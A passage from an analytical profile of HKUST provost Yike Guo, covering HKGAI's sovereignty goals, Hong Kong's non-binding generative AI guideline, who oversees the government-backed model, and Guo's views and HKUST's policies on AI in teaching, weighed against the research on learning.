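Data sovereignty means training on data that represents Hong Kong and stays under local control. V1 relied heavily on public data sets. The centre planned to work with government agencies, archives, legal bodies and healthcare providers through a federated system. Typically, a hospital in such a system would train a copy of the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the weights, so patients' records would stay at the hospital.

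Compute sovereignty means control of the hardware. The centre trained V1 on its own processor cluster, which the paper describes as still quite limited. The centre wanted a larger cluster in the city so that it would depend less on international supply chains.

Model sovereignty means control over how the model develops. The paper acknowledges that V1 depends on DeepSeek and proposes two remedies. One is to build small specialist models that people can fully audit, such as one trained only on Hong Kong case law. The other is to eventually build a general model from scratch, which is still some way off, since HKGAI-V3 is also adapted from DeepSeek.

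Service sovereignty means delivering the benefits through locally controlled applications, such as a government assistant that works in Cantonese first. The centre has made its most visible progress here, with its civil service tools and HKChat.

Governance sovereignty means the region makes its own rules for AI. Han and colleagues promised to replace V1's internal guidelines with a transparent framework, including an independent ethics and oversight board of "diverse local stakeholders". They also promised a written "constitution" for the model, drawing on legal precedent, social norms and the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document. They would apply it through Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles.

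A published constitution would be better than unpublished guidelines because outsiders could compare the model's answers with it. Its drafters would still have to judge what a chatbot should say when someone asks about a protest slogan, since Article 27 of the Basic Law protects freedom of speech while Article 23 requires Hong Kong to prohibit sedition and subversion.

It is unclear whether the board or the constitution exists. The centre's long announcement of HKGAI-V3, eleven months after the paper, covers products, business partners and telecommunications deals but mentions neither. This is only weak evidence that the centre hasn't created them, since a product launch is not the obvious place to introduce an ethics board. But the board does little for public trust if the public can't readily confirm that it exists.

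### A guideline with prohibitions

Han and colleagues also count a government guideline on generative AI among their steps towards governance sovereignty. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office commissioned HKGAI to research and draft it, and released it on 15 April 2025 for developers, service providers and users. The current version, the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), dates from December and sorts AI systems into four tiers.

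| Risk tier | Examples | What the guideline asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that cause harm or affect human safety; subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for developing or deploying them |
| High | Medical diagnosis; self-driving cars | Conformity assessment; human involvement; real-time monitoring |
| Limited | Recruitment tools; educational AI | Transparency; a way for users to opt out; yearly compliance audits |
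| Low | Spam filters; creative tools | Self-certification |

The office defines the top tier as systems that pose "existential threats", but its examples are much broader. Self-driving cars affect human safety, yet they are in the tier below. The examples don't include a general-purpose chatbot, so it is unclear whether HKChat should have an annual audit or could certify itself.

The guideline also lists applications that the law may prohibit, including obscene material, malicious code, instructions for making explosives, and faked media for fraud or public disruption. It acknowledges that the authorities have to balance these limits against the freedom of speech the Basic Law protects.

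The guideline uses the language of prohibition but is not binding, so a company that ignored its four tiers would face no penalty under it. The Digital Policy Office offers it "for reference" and compares it to non-binding guidelines in Singapore and Japan. Marketing-Interactive's *Policy office* described the April version using the phrases "regulatory approach" and "regulatory intensity", and the December version replaces "regulatory" with "governance" in both. Existing laws on matters such as privacy and fraud still apply to AI, and regulators can set rules for their own industries.

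Supporters see this as a strength. One of them, in a newspaper column on the website of AALCO-HKRAC, an arbitration centre in the city, praised the draft's flexibility and preferred it to the European Union's approach. Others want a law. Critics cited in the Legislative Council's note think existing legislation protects the public too little, and in November 2024 the council passed a motion asking the government to study a legal framework for AI.

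The government has moved a little in that direction. At a forum at HKUST in October 2025, the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, confirmed that Hong Kong had no dedicated AI law and announced a working group to review existing laws. Guo also spoke there, and the university's press release quotes him on building an AI framework "with strong governance", which is too general to show whether he wants a law. In a speech in April 2026, the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy, Daniel Cheung, still preferred a flexible framework to "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation" (Cheung, 2026).

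### Who checks the government's model?

The Hong Kong government funds HKGAI, uses its models and issues guidance that the centre drafted. None of these roles is suspicious on its own, since governments often fund research and buy the results, and regulators need advice from people who understand the technology. The guidance is not binding, so drafting it gave the centre little power over its competitors.

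With these roles combined, though, few people have both the authority and the motive to find fault. If HKChat gave a one-sided answer about a government policy, the centre would be judging its own work, and the officials above it would be judging an answer that favoured them. In tests, V1 was much more willing than DeepSeek's model to discuss political topics, which is somewhat reassuring, but the centre ran those tests itself.

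Guo replied in the China Daily interview that government feedback is free of the profit motive, which addresses a worry about companies but not this one. He could fairly add that the realistic alternatives are models from American or mainland companies, over which Hong Kong people have even less influence. That is a good argument for having a local model, but the government need not be the only judge of that model.

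Another possible check is the Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute. The government had set aside HK$1 billion for it, according to *Governing the Future* (Chan, 2025), and Cheung said it would provide safety assessments. Its board chairman, Harry Shum, also chairs the council of HKUST, which leads HKGAI. The institute may do excellent work for other companies, but few people would call it independent if it assessed HKGAI's models.

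Guo and his co-authors answer this question most directly in the HKGAI-V1 paper, which proposes an oversight board. The paper does not specify who would appoint the board's members, whether they could publish their findings, or whether they could delay a release. If the government chose the members and they reported only to the centre, the board would add very little.

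## What has he argued about AI in universities?

As provost of HKUST, Guo has more direct influence over how students use AI than over how governments regulate it. He gave his fullest account of the subject in *Navigating the AI revolution in higher education*, a January 2024 essay for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. He told British universities to become "active adopters" of AI or risk obsolescence.

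Guo thinks universities still give too many marks for recalling and reciting facts, which AI can do in microseconds. He says software is also taking over specialist knowledge, so some careers will disappear, and AI's writing is becoming hard to tell from a person's. He therefore argues that students gain little by competing with AI, and that universities should teach them to understand, criticise and improve what it produces. He imagines an exam hall where students discuss the questions with an AI system and write answers that draw on both its information and their own critical thinking.

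He is right that exams should test more than recall, but criticism depends on knowledge. A medical student who has never learned the normal range for potassium in the blood won't notice when a chatbot gets it wrong. She could look it up, but first she would have to suspect a mistake.

Guo also says that AI cannot provide ethical reasoning, emotional intelligence, or the "goodness and compassion" that he considers part of being human. He wants graduates to provide these in a technologically advanced society. He doesn't explain why AI can't, and his own centre trains models to give acceptable answers to ethical and political questions. One possible defence is that people such as doctors and judges, unlike chatbots, can be held responsible for their decisions. That would be a good reason to keep people in such jobs even if AI reasoned well about ethics, but Guo doesn't give it. He also says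 little about how a university would teach compassion.

### A debate partner for scholars, and a new test for children

Three months earlier, in an interview for Times Higher Education's *AI pioneer* (2023), Guo had described ChatGPT as an "interactive search engine". He predicted that within a couple of years it would become an intellectual sparring partner for academics. The main change would be that it also asked questions. If a user reported chest pain, for example, it should ask about other symptoms. A scientist could propose a hypothesis and get the machine's view of it. Guo also wanted AI to check its assumptions, explain its reasoning and say when it was guessing. He acknowledged that machines were still weak at judgement, but thought a form of common sense was "not far away".

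The prediction has held up well. *Scientist-turned-CUHK president puts independent thinking at heart of AI education* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Dennis Lo, president of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), said scientists who use AI to suggest research directions should disclose its use. His team had used a generative model to find information in DNA sequences that conventional analysis could not easily detect.

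Guo went further on schools in an October 2023 interview with The Times, which EdCentral summarised. He said that the traditional school essay would disappear and that children no longer needed to memorise facts. He said schools should test how well children use AI to write essays, rather than how well they write them alone, and that a good pupil would be one who could prompt AI to write a better essay than classmates who also used it.

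This differs from the skill in his essay on universities, where students question what AI gives them. The two overlap, since a pupil has to recognise a good essay to ask for improvements. But most people learn to recognise good essays partly by writing bad ones, and Guo's proposal would give children less reason to write them.

### Barnett's objection

Most readers who commented on the university essay praised it, but Ronald Barnett, a philosopher of higher education, called it "doubly disturbing". He complained that Guo had ignored serious concerns about the political, social and educational effects of AI. He also said that Guo had not mentioned a university's need for "a spirit of criticality" at its centre, which opens everything to critical review, including universities themselves.

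The first complaint is mostly fair. Guo mentions job losses and fears about originality, but treats both as reasons to change teaching faster. He doesn't discuss biased answers, students' privacy or the power of the companies that supply the models. The omission is surprising because the alignment survey he co-signed had come out only three months before. Even a short essay had room for a sentence or two on these risks.

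Barnett overstates the second complaint. Guo says HKUST's students are "learning to interrogate" AI, and he wants graduates to have the confidence to challenge it. The two disagree about how far the questioning should go. Guo's students would ask whether a particular answer is accurate and how to improve it, while Barnett would also have them ask whether their university should use the system at all, and who benefits if it does. Guo's essay leaves little room for that question because it presents the choice as adoption or obsolescence.

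Barnett also asked how readers could know that a language model hadn't written the essay. He offered no evidence that one had, but the question is a reasonable one to ask someone who says that people can barely tell AI's writing from their own.

### What HKUST did

Hong Kong's universities initially disagreed about ChatGPT. In February 2023 the University of Hong Kong (HKU) banned AI tools in all classes, coursework and assessment unless an instructor gave written permission. HKU called the ban an interim measure, since the semester had already begun and a long-term policy would take time.

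HKUST chose the opposite course the following month. According to the South China Morning Post's *2 universities in Hong Kong embrace use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, Guo and Jimmy Fung, the associate provost for teaching and learning, announced the policy in an email to staff, two days after a meeting with heads of departments and divisions. Teachers could set their own rules at first, and would later choose among four options for assessment: a full restriction, a limit on which tools students could use, a limit on what they could use any tool for, or no restriction. A task force of staff and students would work out a longer-term strategy. Students still had to cite their sources and make sure that the work was their own.

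HKUST describes itself as the first university in Hong Kong to embrace generative AI for teaching, though CUHK announced its guidelines on the same day as Guo's email. CUHK was more cautious and required students to get a tutor's permission before using AI for assignments. Butts reported in *How will ChatGPT and AI transform education?* that HKUST would give professors at least HK$10 million in May 2023 for projects and courses involving generative AI.

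In October Guo told Times Higher Education that worries about cheating had "faded away". He described the policy as liberal, with each professor free to decide whether to use AI. The worries may have faded partly because using AI with a teacher's permission no longer counted as cheating. He also said that teachers had to set harder tests that AI could not easily answer, and that the business school had replaced essay-style exam questions with more debate. These changes are more cautious than the exam he imagined in his essay, in which AI helps with the answers.

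HKU dropped its ban on students using AI tools in August 2023. Ian Holliday, its vice-president for teaching and learning, told RTHK that in February the university had lacked the policies to make AI use fair for all its students (*HKU drops ban on students using AI tools*, 2023). HKU waited about six months, which seems a modest delay for working out the rules first.

HKUST's approach has changed little since then. Teachers still set the rules for their own courses, and since autumn 2023 they have had to tell students in writing which option they chose, according to *Guidelines & Principles on Using Generative AI for Higher Education* (McMinn and Lu, 2026). The university consulted staff and students on this policy. A guidebook from July 2026 helps teachers write course rules and design assessments in which AI supports learning, though only people with an HKUST login can open it.

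CUHK now sorts its courses into three categories: those that require AI, those that allow it if students disclose it, and those that prohibit it. Bahk reported that Lo wants students to get used to AI without losing the ability to solve problems by traditional methods. The categories are simpler than HKUST's four original options, which distinguished between kinds of tool and kinds of use but did not include compulsory AI. In practice the two universities' policies are now similar, and a student at either may find AI welcome in one course and forbidden in the next. Guo's university is therefore less insistent on AI than he was in his essay, where he told British universities that they had to adopt it.

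In April 2025 HKUST added HKGAI-V1 to its campus AI platform. Liu reported in The Standard that staff and students could use it for free alongside 10 other models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The university suggested using it for classroom discussion, reasoning and reflection. In HKUST's *Chat with HKGAI V1*, Guo said the model would provide teaching resources that suit Hong Kong's culture.

Guo was on both sides of this arrangement, but this is less of a concern because the platform offers other models and nobody has to rely on his. A class could also usefully put the same question about the 2019 protests to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and HKGAI-V1, compare what each answer leaves out, and ask who decided what it should contain. This would come close to the kind of criticism Barnett wanted.

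The essay's main example of HKUST's teaching is the course "AI Literacy and Critical Thinking: Survival Skills for a Changing World". Guo says that its students learn to question AI and work in partnership with it, but he doesn't describe the lessons. HKUST offered a course on similar themes, *AI and Society*, in autumn 2025. According to its description, students use AI for various tasks and study ethics, social justice, and the benefits and existential risks of AI. This content addresses Barnett's first complaint better than the essay does.

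### Do students learn more with AI?

Guo wrote that HKUST's students had become more engaged, more innovative and deeper in their analysis, but he gave no figures. HKUST's list of his press coverage includes a stronger claim. In an October 2023 headline, the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po reported that HKUST was making good use of ChatGPT and that students were learning "two times faster" (快兩倍). The headline doesn't identify the task, the comparison group or the test. The number isn't usable evidence without those details, because students might finish an assignment in half the time without learning its content in half the time.

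In *Embracing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Higher Education*, HKUST researchers He, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 680 students about ChatGPT. About 45% used it more than five times a week and 92% intended to continue, according to the university's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). These results show that ChatGPT was popular, but not whether it helped students learn, because they may like a tool simply for saving them effort.

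Measuring AI's effect requires a fair comparison, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the AI. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education and found that only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used experiments or similar designs, but only 32 met the standard. The review is mainly for schools, but most of its new studies took place in universities and colleges, so it is relevant to HKUST.

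Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones with it, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote without it. Two studies found that American students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI.

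These findings count against what Guo told The Times, since a child who prompts AI to write an essay is using it to produce work. They are more consistent with his essay for universities. In one of the chatbot studies, the students who learned most were better at prompting AI and at filtering and checking its answers, which are the skills he wants universities to teach.

Guo could object that students took many of these tests without AI, which they will have throughout their careers. That is a reasonable point about some skills, since few people now need to do long division by hand. But it doesn't account for a Canadian study in the same review, in which beginners who used AI to generate complete programs did well on the coding task but showed limited understanding of the solution. Guo's reform was meant to help students criticise and improve what AI gives them, and students with so little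 understanding can't do much of either.

His claim about engagement has a similar weakness. Walker and colleagues describe studies of American and German undergraduates in which AI made the work feel easier or more pleasant without improving what they learned. Barshay (2026) reported in *Same researcher, opposite results* that an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades, while a little AI-powered practice in mathematics may have helped struggling younger pupils.

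At the start of 2026, the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI harmed learning when used without guidelines or guardrails. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) found some cause for optimism after reading more than 75 studies. He thinks students should restrain themselves in advance, because the easy answer is always available. A written course rule can provide some of that restraint, which supports HKUST's policy if teachers choose the rules well.

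HKUST could help find out which rules work. In a large course taught in several groups, it could randomly assign each group a different AI rule, then examine every student twice, once with AI and once without. The exam with AI would measure the skill Guo considers most important, and the other would measure how much students understood on their own. Comparing existing courses would be misleading, because teachers who allow AI probably differ from those who forbid it, and so do their subjects.
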